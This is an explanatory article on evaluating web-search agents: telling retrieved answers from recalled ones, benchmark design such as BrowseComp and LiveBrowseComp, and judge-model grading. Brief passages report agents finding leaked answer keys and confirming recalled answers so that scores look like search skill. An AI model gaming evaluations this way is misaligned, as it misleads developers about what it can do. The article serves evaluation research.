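# Checking that a web-search agent's answer comes from the pages it retrieved

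## Why a correct answer may not come from the search

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and then answers a question. Developers usually test such agents on closed-ended questions, which have one short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. The grader compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, which the question's makers recorded as correct. The mark shows whether the agent's answer is right, but not where it came from. The model may have learned the answer in training rather than from the pages it opened. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its training alone.

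*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example run in which an agent is asked at which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 studied. The agent first searched for "President elected in Abkhazia 2025 university education" and got news items that named Badra Gunba as the winner but didn't mention Gunba's studies. It then searched for "Badra Gunba university education". According to two of the five results, Gunba entered the economics faculty of Abkhazian State University in 1998. According to two others, Gunba graduated in 2003 from the agrarian university in Saratov, Russia. The agent stopped there without opening a page, since the snippets (the short extracts that a search engine shows with each link) were enough.

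The trajectory of such a run is the ordered record of the agent's visible reasoning, its searches, the results and any pages it opened. Someone who knows nothing about Abkhazian politics can follow this trajectory to the answer, Saratov. But a model trained on text from after the election might have answered Saratov without searching, and the grader would have given it the same mark.

### BrowseComp and its scores

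The typical benchmark for search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. Human writers made the questions hard to solve and the answers short and easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions at the time.

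The best agents now answer more than nine in ten questions correctly. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi-K3 at 91.2% in a table comparing search agents. The two highest scores in *BrowseComp*, LLM Reference's running list of published results, are 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 (November 2026). R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together.

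Small gaps between these figures mean little, because the test set-ups differ. Moonshot allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro up to 500 steps and compacted its context (replaced the accumulated record with a shorter one) whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. Meituan used its own software and allowed LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024 rounds. In Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3 scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% without it.

On the full set, 92.1% is about 1,166 correct answers, but we can't tell from the score how many of them came from the search. The 2025 screening doesn't settle this either, because it covered particular models that are now old. A current model has trained on newer text, which may include discussion of the questions.

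### Four routes to a correct answer

A search benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent that lacks the answer can retrieve text that contains or implies it, then report what it found. Deng and colleagues define this process precisely by describing an idealised solver. The solver builds its queries only from names and values that appear in the question or in text it has already retrieved. It uses no prior knowledge specific to the question, and it answers only when the retrieved evidence verifies enough of the question's conditions to single out one candidate.

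The solver may not need to verify every condition in a question. A subset of the conditions is identifying if the correct answer is the only candidate that satisfies all the conditions in it, and the solver may stop once its evidence verifies any identifying subset. In the Abkhazia question, the condition "a university that the president attended" leaves two candidates in the retrieved snippets, and "agrarian" removes one of them.

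A model may recall the correct answer from training and give it without searching, or after searches that found nothing useful. A lucky guess looks the same in the record, and guesses at short answers are sometimes right.

In confirmation, the model recalls a candidate answer and then searches to check it. On the Abkhazia question, an agent might start with the query "Badra Gunba Saratov agrarian university", which contains the answer before the agent has retrieved any page. Deng and colleagues count this among the shortcuts that let an agent skip the evidence-gathering a question was written to require. This is fine for someone who only wants to know where Gunba studied, and checking a recalled answer is better than relying on memory alone. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the score to measure how well the agent finds things it does not know.

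Finally, an agent can find a published answer key in its search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's answers leak onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. An agent that uses one of these pages has retrieved its answer, but it has copied someone else's solution.

### Derivable answers and derived answers

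An answer is derivable if a reader could reach it using only the retrieved text in the trajectory. The reference answer may or may not be derivable, and the agent's answer may or may not be correct, which gives four possible cases.

| | Reference answer derivable | Reference answer not derivable |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent correct** | The retrieved text was sufficient. The agent may have read the answer, confirmed a recollection or copied a key. | The agent recalled or guessed the answer, or the log is missing something it saw. |
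| **Agent incorrect** | The agent had the evidence and did not turn it into the right answer. | The search missed the evidence, and recall did not make up for it. |

Marking answers only against a reference answer gives the same credit whether the agent found the answer in the retrieved pages or recalled it from training. An agent that recalls many of its correct answers will look like a good searcher on familiar subjects. But it can't recall last week's events or a company's internal documents, so its benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will answer questions about them.

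*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Ganguly, 2026) reports many examples of the lower left cell. Using BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, Ganguly took wrong answers that models had given without any tools, replayed them in the conversation as if the model had just said them, and then supplied passages containing the right answer. The main study covered four open-weight models and 709 questions. When the replayed answer sounded confident, the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 16.1 percentage points. When the user also insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and by 12.6 for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss lost a correct answer this way, it more often declined to answer than repeated the error. In a separate test in which the agents ran their own searches, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no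 answer in 19 of 51 episodes, with the decisive passage already in its context.

A wrong answer can also have support in the retrieved pages. If the agent in the Abkhazia example had replied "Abkhazian State University", two snippets would have supported it as a place where Gunba studied, and only the word "agrarian" in the question would have ruled it out. A checker therefore needs to confirm that the text supports the answer to the specific question asked, not just that the answer appears somewhere in the pages.

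A derived answer is one that the agent actually reached from the retrieved text. This is a stronger claim than derivability, and inspecting the pages cannot establish it. Suppose two agents issue the same queries and receive the same results. One could not answer where Gunba studied until it found the information in the snippets. The other could have answered "Saratov" before searching, and it reported the answer it already had. Anyone who judges only by the retrieved text must pass both.

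Even the queries may not show whether a model found the answer in its search results or already remembered it. In the printed run, the first query takes its words from the question and the second uses a name from the first query's results, so both satisfy the rule for the idealised solver. A model that relied on the results would search this way, but so would one that had the answer in memory and had learned to search methodically before replying.

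Ganguly's results show that an answer already in the conversation can outweigh a passage that contradicts it. If a wrong answer can do that, a correct one can presumably also reach the final response with little contribution from the passages. Nobody would notice, because the answer is right and the pages support it. The experiments did not test this directly, since they replayed wrong answers and placed them in the conversation rather than in the model's memory.

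### Why APTBench needed a filter

For some purposes derivability is what matters, and APTBench is a clear case. Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in October 2025 to estimate how good an agent a base model could become. A base model has had its main training on text but not the later tuning that teaches it to follow instructions. Developers want that estimate early because changing a model's core abilities after the main training is expensive and often works badly. But a base model cannot run a search task from start to finish, so the researchers had tuned agents do the tasks, kept the successful trajectories, and cut them into multiple-choice and text-completion items that a base model can handle.

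In 350 of these items, the base model receives a question and the full search and browsing trajectory and has to complete the final answer. If the answer is not in the trajectory, the item tests memory, because even a model that reads carefully will fail unless it has memorized the fact.

Qin and colleagues filtered the trajectories in two stages. A language model first compared each agent's answer with the reference and discarded the trajectories where they disagreed. People then verified that the correct answer could be derived from the searches and pages. They said the human stage was meant to limit hallucination and the influence of the model's internal knowledge, either of which can produce an answer that matches the reference but has no support in the agent's pages.

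The human stage matters because DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two models that generated the trajectories, and its base version was among the models that Qin and colleagues later tested. Without that stage, questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered from memory could have become test items, and the base version could have completed them from much the same memory. The multiple-choice items carried a similar risk. In these, the base model is given the opening steps of a trajectory and picks the next one, and the step that the agent actually took counts as correct. If an agent stopped searching because it already had the answer from memory, "end the task" would be the correct choice and "keep browsing" a wrong one, even though the pages it retrieved had not settled the question.

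The filter removes items that could be solved only from memory but keeps those that a base model could solve either by reading or by recall, so a correct answer may still come from memory. On the English answer-completion items, exact matches range from 24.5% for Llama3.2-3B to 45.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of that gap may come from the larger model knowing more. Measuring how much would require giving the same base models the questions without the trajectories.

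### What to log

Anyone who checks a trajectory later has only what the developer saved, and a search on the live web is hard to repeat, because both pages and rankings change. A log that supports the checks in the following sections needs five things:

- The exact text of every query. A name that turns up in a query before it has turned up in the question or in any result must have come from the model.
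- Every snippet, including those under links that the agent never opened. In the Abkhazia run the snippets are the only evidence there is, so a log of opened pages would make a well-supported answer look like recall.
- The full text of each page as the agent received it. An address is not enough, since the page may change and the browsing tool may have passed on only part of it. Listing a page among the results is no proof of reading either: when Ganguly placed a page with the answer at the top of the results, the agents often left the decisive source unopened. If the system compacts its context, the log should keep both the original text and the shortened version that replaced it.
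- A timestamp for each event. Agents can send several searches at once, and without times or a strict sequence nobody can say whether the answer appeared first in a result or in the agent's own words. The run that Qin and colleagues print is in order but has no times.
- All visible reasoning, from before the opening search onwards. An agent that writes "this is probably Saratov" and then searches has shown that it was confirming. One that writes nothing of the kind may have had the answer all the same, and Deng and colleagues accordingly treat early naming of the answer as a sign in behaviour, which does not directly reveal what the model knew.

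## Choosing questions that memory cannot answer

Question writers can do some of the checking before any agent runs by choosing questions that the model cannot answer from memory. Recall then can't explain a correct answer, which makes the agent's trajectory easier to interpret. Writers have tried to rule out recall by choosing obscure facts, discarding questions that a model can already answer, wording clues to reveal less, and using facts too new to be in the training text.

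### Writing backwards from obscure facts

Qin and colleagues took the closed-ended questions for APTBench from a set of 245 that Xi, Lin and colleagues describe in *InfoDeepSeek* (May 2025). Seven annotators wrote these questions by starting from a fact on a credible page and composing a question to which that fact was the only answer.

The annotators soon noticed that models could answer many multi-step questions, and many about recent events, from memory or after one search. So they began with what the paper calls anchor knowledge, usually a fact that is obscure or hard to find among misleading search results. They found many of these facts on pages in less widely used languages. They then linked each anchor fact to more ordinary facts so that the question took more steps to answer.

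One question is where the 50th president of a certain country, who is also a comedian, got a master's degree. Many search results point to Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine, but the right person is Jimmy Morales of Guatemala. His English Wikipedia page lists a master's degree from Mariano Gálvez University. An archived page in Spanish lists a second, in media management from Universidad Panamericana, and the reference answer includes both. A model that relies on common English text will probably name the wrong president or give half the answer.

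Each question also needed a single answer that would not change. The annotators compared several independent sources, sometimes including different language versions of the same Wikipedia article, and added a date to any question whose answer might change. Two verifiers then separately checked the question, the answer and the sources. If both passed the question, an adjudicator accepted it. Otherwise, a further review corrected or rejected it. The annotators recorded the supporting pages for every question, and the answer and source at each step for multi-step questions. Readers can therefore compare an agent's trajectory with at least one known route, although the agent may reach the same answer through other pages.

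The weak point is the difficulty filter, which can keep questions that one model answers correctly. The annotators gave each draft question to OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, allowed each model one web search, and dropped the question only if both answered correctly. The verifiers repeated the test, which made six results per question. When the results conflicted, they kept the question if at least three of the six were wrong, so a question could stay in even if GPT-4o got it right every time, as long as DeepSeek-R1 always got it wrong. One of the two examples printed in the paper seems to be such a question. It asks who won the 2022 Grammy for songwriter of the year, an award that did not exist until 2023, and its record marks it as difficult for DeepSeek-R1 but not for GPT-4o.

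Because both models could search, the filter is also a poor test of memory. A model may know an answer but get the question wrong after reading unhelpful pages, and Xi and colleagues found that this happens often. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly without retrieval and measured the share it got wrong when it searched. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the share was 60.34%. The smallest whole numbers that give this percentage are 35 out of 58, which would mean the model knew the answers to 58 of the 245 questions, nearly a quarter. It would then have answered 23 of those 58 correctly when it searched. Since it answered 55 questions correctly with search, about four in ten of its correct answers may have been to questions it did not need to search for.

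By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 could answer 19 questions from memory. That is a smaller problem, but DeepSeek-V3 generated some of APTBench's trajectories, so Qin and colleagues had reason not to rely on the choice of questions alone.

### Testing questions with the tools removed

Taking away the search tools tests memory more directly. *SearchArt* (2026), a technical report by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a filter that does this for questions generated to train search agents. The same filter would work for a benchmark. A baseline model attempts each question N times with no tools, and an automatic checker compares its answers with the reference answer. If any attempt is correct, the team removes the question or gives it a lower priority, so some of these questions may remain in the training set.

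The filter catches questions that a model reliably knows but misses many that it sometimes knows. If a model recalls an answer in 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it fails four times in a row with probability 0.9^4, so about 66% of such questions get through the filter. In general, a question that the model recalls with probability p gets through N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 50%, only about 6% of questions get through four attempts. To get the rate for the 10% questions below 5%, the team would need 29 attempts at each one.

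The questions that survive are just as easy to recall as before. If the same model has a 10% chance of recalling the answer to each surviving question on any one attempt, then in four more attempts it will recall the answer at least once for about 34% of them. Recall alone would therefore give a score of about 34% under pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct, but only 10% under avg@4, which averages accuracy over the four attempts.

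Like BrowseComp's original screening, the filter covers only the model the team ran it on, so a benchmark needs to be tested again with each new model.

A model can also fail a question because the question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. The Huawei team therefore gives the baseline model search tools and another N attempts, then passes the questions it solves in at most half of these attempts to a stronger agent. The team keeps a question if the stronger agent reaches the reference answer at least once, and discards it otherwise. The stronger agent might still have answered from memory. To reduce this risk, the team has a language model judge the successful trajectories, partly on how well external evidence supports them.

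### Wording questions so that they resist shortcuts

Filters only act on questions that someone has already written. Deng and colleagues instead set out to create questions that memory cannot answer. Their pipeline, FORT, also makes training questions, and it is based on an explanation of how a question with many clues can still be easy.

The account begins with the idealised solver described earlier. Let P be any identifying subset of the question's conditions. Two quantities limit how cheaply the solver can verify P. M(P) is the smallest number of retrievals that could gather the evidence, if the solver could issue any query it liked. d(P) is the smallest possible length for the longest chain of dependent queries, in which each query needs a name or value that an earlier result supplied. The solver needs at least as many retrievals as the larger of the two, so the cheapest route to the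 answer costs at least

min over P of max{M(P), d(P)}.

The minimum number of searches accounts for every set of clues that identifies the answer, including any the question writer overlooked. A question with ten clues therefore needs only one search if a single query, built from words in the question, returns enough to settle the answer.

Evidence co-coverage is the risk that one page verifies several clues at once, which lowers M(P). Deng and colleagues describe a long question about a Pacific holding company that grew out of a hotelier's businesses in Apia, Samoa. An agent's first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and described its tourism and hospitality activities and its assets across the Pacific. To reduce the risk of co-coverage, FORT collects facts from different kinds of sources, such as web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It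 also derives facts that no single page is likely to state. For example, if two separate records each list a different musician as playing at the same venue, the question can say that the two musicians played at the same venue.

A single clue sometimes gives away the answer, or nearly does. One example question asks for a year and offers four clues, but searching for just one of them, the first regular colour broadcast by a US television network, was enough to bring up 1951. FORT therefore uses a language model to pick facts that reveal little individually but together identify the answer. For Marie Curie, "worked at a university in France" is a better clue than her Nobel Prizes in two different sciences.

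Deng and colleagues call names, numbers and phrases in the question "exposed constants" if an agent can paste them straight into a search engine. These lower d(P) because the agent doesn't have to discover them. For example, a question about a Canadian union leader repeated the leader's remark that people wanted to work rather than protest. The agent searched for the phrase, and the results named Jack Munro. FORT replaces the names of intermediate people and places with descriptions such as "the institution", and makes exact values vaguer without making them false. The year 1863 becomes the second half of the nineteenth century, and an age of 42 becomes a multiple of six.

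The remaining risk, prior-knowledge binding, concerns memory directly. Given a roundabout question about a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a legendary queen, the model proposed Cleopatra before searching. FORT builds its questions around obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page. A strong agent then tries each draft question, and if the agent names the answer before finding it, the pipeline changes the subject or the path of evidence.

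The other controls also seem to help prevent the agent from answering from memory. Deng and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline and ran an agent on 3,000 questions for each version. With the full pipeline, the agent solved 64.2% of the questions, and in 12.7% of those successes it had named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved text.

| Version of FORT | Questions solved | Successes with the answer named first |
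|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 64.2% | 12.7% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 13.7% |
| Without vaguer values | 78.8% | 14.8% |
| Without obscure subjects | 72.0% | 15.3% |
| Without all six controls | 92.0% | 26.1% |

This makes sense because a distinctive clue helps a model recall the answer as well as search for it. Even with the full pipeline, the answer comes first in about one in eight successes, so obscure subjects make recall less common but don't rule it out.

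Vague clues also have a drawback, because more than one answer may fit them. Three annotators audited 150 finished FORT questions, along with the earlier drafts of those that the pipeline had revised. Of the drafts, which the strong agent had failed to solve, 72% had a unique answer. Revision raised this to 90%, and the figure was 94% for questions that needed no revision. When a question has more than one valid answer, an agent that gives a different one from the answer key will be marked wrong.

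### Using facts from the last 90 days

A model cannot have memorized a fact that did not exist when its training ended. *LiveBrowseComp*, a benchmark released in May 2026, therefore uses 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days.

The project started from six constantly updated databases covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. Developers can update a model within days of a major event, so choosing recent facts was not enough, and the researchers also filtered out anything widely reported. The news source alone shrank from about 459,000 articles to about 1,000. The researchers also dropped facts that might still change, such as a film's total box-office takings.

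Human annotators wrote the questions. To qualify, each had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. Each question they wrote had to have one short answer, and that answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text. The annotators recorded every page they visited and assembled an evidence chain, which lists pages and the fact each one establishes. One question describes an eight-minute film from March 2026 by its two production companies, its themes and the artist who directed and starred in it. The chain for this question contains the film's database entry, a page explaining one company's name, and a page of production details.

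A separate team then reviewed every question in three ways:

- Verifiers followed the evidence chain and confirmed that the answer met every condition. To look for rival answers, the researchers ran four models eight times each on the question with search tools, and the verifiers checked every different answer that came back.
- Three people who had not seen the question tried to solve it with web search. If any of them managed it within 30 minutes, the question was too easy and the team excluded it.
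- For each recent page in the chain, verifiers searched for an older page that established the same fact. If they found older substitutes for all of the recent pages, they discarded the question.

Three verifiers carried out each check without knowing who the others were, and a fourth compared their results.

The check on dates requires only one new fact somewhere in the chain, so the answer itself can be old. One published example starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and ends by asking for the year of an older one, 2020. The answer to another is WorkTime, a software product affected by a recent vulnerability. Most of the clues concern the product's name, a report from about 2021 and a Canadian developer named after a nesting bird. Someone who already knew the product could probably name it without hearing of the vulnerability. The older clues may by themselves form what Deng and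 colleagues call an identifying subset.

This gap made little difference for the 11 models tested. In a closed-book test, where the models had no tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp, or fewer than seven of 335 questions. Closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus ranged from about 20% to 44%. Recall can therefore explain very few of these models' correct answers on LiveBrowseComp.

### What the lower scores show

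With search allowed, all 11 models did much worse on the new questions than on the other benchmark. The table gives avg@4 on both benchmarks, and every run used the same agent software.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
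| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The researchers attribute the drop to agents no longer being able to rely on memory when search falls short. They argue that agents on BrowseComp often search to confirm what they already suspect, which doesn't work when the facts are new.

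To test the alternative explanation that the new questions are simply harder, the researchers had another group of people attempt questions from both benchmarks, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time on both. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for a person with a search engine.

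The human comparison is weaker evidence that the questions are equally hard for an agent with a different search engine. All the agents used one search service, which returned up to ten results per query, a limitation the paper acknowledges. That service may not index an obscure page that is a few weeks old, or may rank it low, even if a person browsing freely would find it. Running the agents again with a second service would show how much the choice of service affects the results. Leaked answer keys may also have raised the agents' BrowseComp scores without any help from memory, and the human comparison can't rule that out.

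The changes in ranking need more cautious interpretation. GLM 5.1 ranked first among the seven open-weight models and fourth overall on BrowseComp, but seventh overall on LiveBrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, these changes are consistent with the idea that models that relied more on memory for their BrowseComp scores lost more when memory no longer helped.

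The paper's closed-book figures give this only weak support. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions at least once in four attempts, and Kimi-K2.5 answered 19.7%. If memory explained which models' scores fell furthest, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost far more than Kimi-K2.5, but it lost 32.4 points and Kimi-K2.5 lost 30.1.

The researchers also find that scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, a similar benchmark in Chinese, have a Pearson correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. For BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, the correlation is 0.53. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is 0.87 for the first pair and 0.74 for the second. The researchers conclude that scores on an older, fixed benchmark do not reliably indicate how well a model searches for new facts.

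Eleven models are too few to support that conclusion. With 11 points, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.53 runs from about −0.1 to 0.86, which includes 0.79. Most of the drop also comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. The scores in the table give a Pearson correlation of 0.58 and a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, slightly above the published values. Without DeepSeek v3.2, they rise to 0.81 and 0.92. For the same ten models, the correlations between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, are slightly lower, at 0.74 and 0.86. DeepSeek v3.2 may depend less on memory than the others do, or something in the set-up may have lowered its BrowseComp score, but one model isn't enough to tell which.

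The gap between the best and worst open-weight models shrank from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp, which the researchers see as the advantage of broad knowledge disappearing. But all the scores are lower on LiveBrowseComp, so a smaller gap is to be expected. The best open-weight model scored 1.32 times as high as the worst on BrowseComp and 1.37 times as high on LiveBrowseComp, so the relative gap did not shrink.

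The general drop is therefore much better supported than the claim about rankings. Every model lost at least 13.8 points on questions that people found no harder, and 10 of the 11 lost more than 20. Some of that loss probably comes from memory, but the experiment can't show how much for any one model.

### How long recency protects a question

The facts behind LiveBrowseComp date from early 2026, so a model trained on later data may have read about them. The questions and their answers are also now public. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) call benchmark-specific information memorised in training "internal leakage". The closed-book scores below 2% come from the 11 models in the original test, which included none of the agents that now score above 90% on BrowseComp.

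Of the 245 questions in InfoDeepSeek, 48 concern events that were recent when the annotators wrote them in 2025. These were probably the hardest to answer from memory at the time, but current models may well have trained on text about those events.

In October 2026 Pang and colleagues reported LiveBrowseComp scores of 31.3% for Glasseeker-9B, a small open model that they had trained for search, and 28% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used different agent software and blocked pages known to host benchmark answers, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, so its score dropped 30.3 points on LiveBrowseComp, close to the average drop of 28.6 points for the original 11 models. Newer models' scores will be harder to interpret unless someone repeats the closed-book test for each model.

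The other remedy is to keep replacing the questions. This is expensive for LiveBrowseComp, which uses human writers and several rounds of review, and its paper says the method is difficult to scale. *EvoBrowseComp* (June 2026) automates the whole process. One agent searches the live web for fresh facts and writes questions from them, while another checks whether the sources are credible and consistent and removes facts that are too widely known. *EvoBrowseComp* tests models with and without tools on its first release of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions.

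New questions then take little work to produce, but nobody follows each evidence chain by hand. Deng and colleagues audited their questions, which also came from an automatic pipeline, and 6% to 10% lacked a unique answer even after the pipeline's checks. When a benchmark is refreshed this way, people should review at least a sample of each new batch.

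## First stage: comparing the answer with the reference

After an agent has run, the developer first checks whether its answers match the references. APTBench's filter left this to a language model, which researchers call a judge model when it is used in this way. The comparison usually has five steps:

1. **Extract the final answer.** Agents tend to wrap the answer in explanation. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reprints BrowseComp's grading prompt, under which the judge writes down the exact final answer, or "None" if the response doesn't contain one.
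2. **Normalise its form.** "1 March 2025" and "2025-03-01" are the same date, and a name is the same with or without "the". Fixed rules can handle such cases, or the judge can allow for them.
3. **Compare it with the reference.** Under the BrowseComp prompt, the judge may accept a number within a small margin of error. It must not try to solve the question or argue for a different answer.
4. **Resolve disagreement.** If two judges give different verdicts, a third judge or a person decides.
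5. **Discard the mismatches.** Judge failures can add to these. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, count an answer as wrong if the judge's reply contains no readable yes or no.

### Exact matching or a judge model

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after some normalisation. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones.

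*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares one person's labels with a rule that looks for a particular value in an answer. The rule found 24 of the 34 answers that stated the value, and none that didn't. The ten it missed wrote it in another form, such as "20 percent" for a fifth. Normalising numbers and articles recovered all ten, although other answers will vary in ways no rule anticipates.

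*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared exact matching and model judges with human marks on 1,288 answers that eight models gave to reading-comprehension questions. The correlation with the human marks averaged 0.22 for exact matching and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama 3.1 70B's answers never matched the reference exactly, often because of small differences such as "93.5%" for "93.5". The judges did well on numbers and dates but less well on job titles. The researchers had sampled 200 questions and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong, a problem that neither method can fix.

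Scoring by shared words, as the F1 measure does, is a compromise, but it can favor a wrong answer. For the Abkhazia question, APTBench's reference is "Saratov State Agrarian University". The wrong answer "Abkhazian State University" scores 0.57 because it shares two words with the reference, while "Saratov" scores 0.40. Ho and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between F1 and the human marks.

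A judge model handles differences in wording much better, provided it has the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using mathematics problems that a rule-based checker could also mark. They used Scott's π to measure how well the judge agreed with the checker, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, since comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem.

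The two methods also work well together. Ho and colleagues suggest using a judge only for the answers that fail an exact match.

### How InfoDeepSeek's judges work

Qin and colleagues followed the marking procedure Xi and colleagues designed for InfoDeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash each mark the answer separately. If they disagree, GPT-4o-mini or a person also marks it, and the majority verdict is used. Xi and colleagues chose two judges from different developers because a model may favour its own answers.

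At first, the judges used one prompt for every question. An answer could add detail, but it had to agree with the reference on times, places and people and include every item the reference listed. Saying "I don't know" counted as wrong. If the reference mentioned a false premise in the question, the answer had to point it out.

The judges often got this last rule wrong, and about 11% of the questions have a false premise. One question asks whether Yamoussoukro is the capital of "the East African country of Côte d'Ivoire". The reference answer is yes, with the correction that the country is in West Africa. The agent confirmed the capital without correcting the region, and the judge accepted the answer. The judges also made the opposite mistake. Another question asks what novels Iceland's prime minister in 1904 had written. The agent failed to identify the prime minister and suggested that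 the question might have a false premise. The judge accepted this, although the reference answer names a novel.

Xi and colleagues then added a statement beginning "This question contains a false premise" to the reference answers for false-premise questions. They also wrote two separate prompts, and the one for ordinary questions states that the premise is sound, so an answer that disputes it is wrong. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with human marking rose from 95.57% to 99.29%, and the Gemini judge's rose from 96.43% to 98.71%.

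The paper doesn't give the number of answers in this comparison, but 700 is the smallest number that could produce all four percentages. If there were 700, DeepSeek-V3's errors fell from 31 to 5 and the Gemini judge's from 25 to 9. Both improvements are clear, but the new prompts were written to fix failures the researchers had already seen, so they may help less on other benchmarks. The human marks aren't perfect either, since the two people who marked each answer agreed 97% of the time and a third person settled the rest.

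These percentages also combine two kinds of error. A false rejection throws away a good trajectory, while a false acceptance puts a wrong answer into the filtered set. Both failures described above are false acceptances, but Xi and colleagues don't report how common each kind of error was.

### What a shortened reference hides

InfoDeepSeek's references often include the intermediate steps. The answer about the comedian president, for example, identifies him as Jimmy Morales and then lists his two degrees. Such references are too long for a base model to reproduce exactly, so Qin and colleagues used a language model to shorten each one to the last step's answer and to standardise dates and numbers. They dropped answers that were still too long or that named several entities, and people checked the rest.

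The shorter reference makes exact matching practical but no longer tests the earlier steps. Suppose a question asks for the birth year of a film's director, and the reference is "1951". A model that identifies the wrong director will still be marked right if both directors were born that year. Including the director's name in the reference would expose the mistake. The risk is highest for years, countries and small numbers, where many different mistakes can still lead to the right answer, and much lower when the answer is something as specific as a particular agrarian university.

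APTBench shortened its reference answers after filtering the trajectories, so the shortening mainly affects how the base models' answers are marked. If a developer filters trajectories against short references, their brevity can affect which trajectories are kept. If the question writers recorded the answer to each step, as InfoDeepSeek's did, the developer can also compare the names in the trajectory with those answers.

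### Why small errors matter on hard questions

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. The judge wrongly rejects 3% of the right answers and wrongly accepts 3% of the wrong ones. On average, it accepts 145.5 of the 150 right answers and 25.5 of the 850 wrong ones. Although 97% of its verdicts are correct, about 15% of the 171 answers it accepts are wrong.

The table applies the same judge to easier and harder sets of questions.

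| Answers that are right | Score the judge reports | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11.5% | 23.8% |
| 15% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 0.3% |

On hard questions, agents give many more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so wrong answers make up a larger share of those the judge accepts. With the default search engine, the agents that Xi and colleagues tested got between 9% and 22% of InfoDeepSeek's questions right, so a filter could realistically have to work with agents this inaccurate.

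Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the score with a formula published in 1978. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The true accuracy is then

(reported score − f) / (s − f).

In the invented example, this gives (0.171 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.15. The correction fixes the score but doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong, so it can't be used to remove them from a filtered set.

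The developer also has to estimate s and f from answers that people have marked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates and the number of marked answers. The number matters because a small sample can miss rare errors. For example, a judge that accepts 3% of wrong answers has about a 5% chance of accepting none in a sample of 100 wrong answers.

### How often judges err

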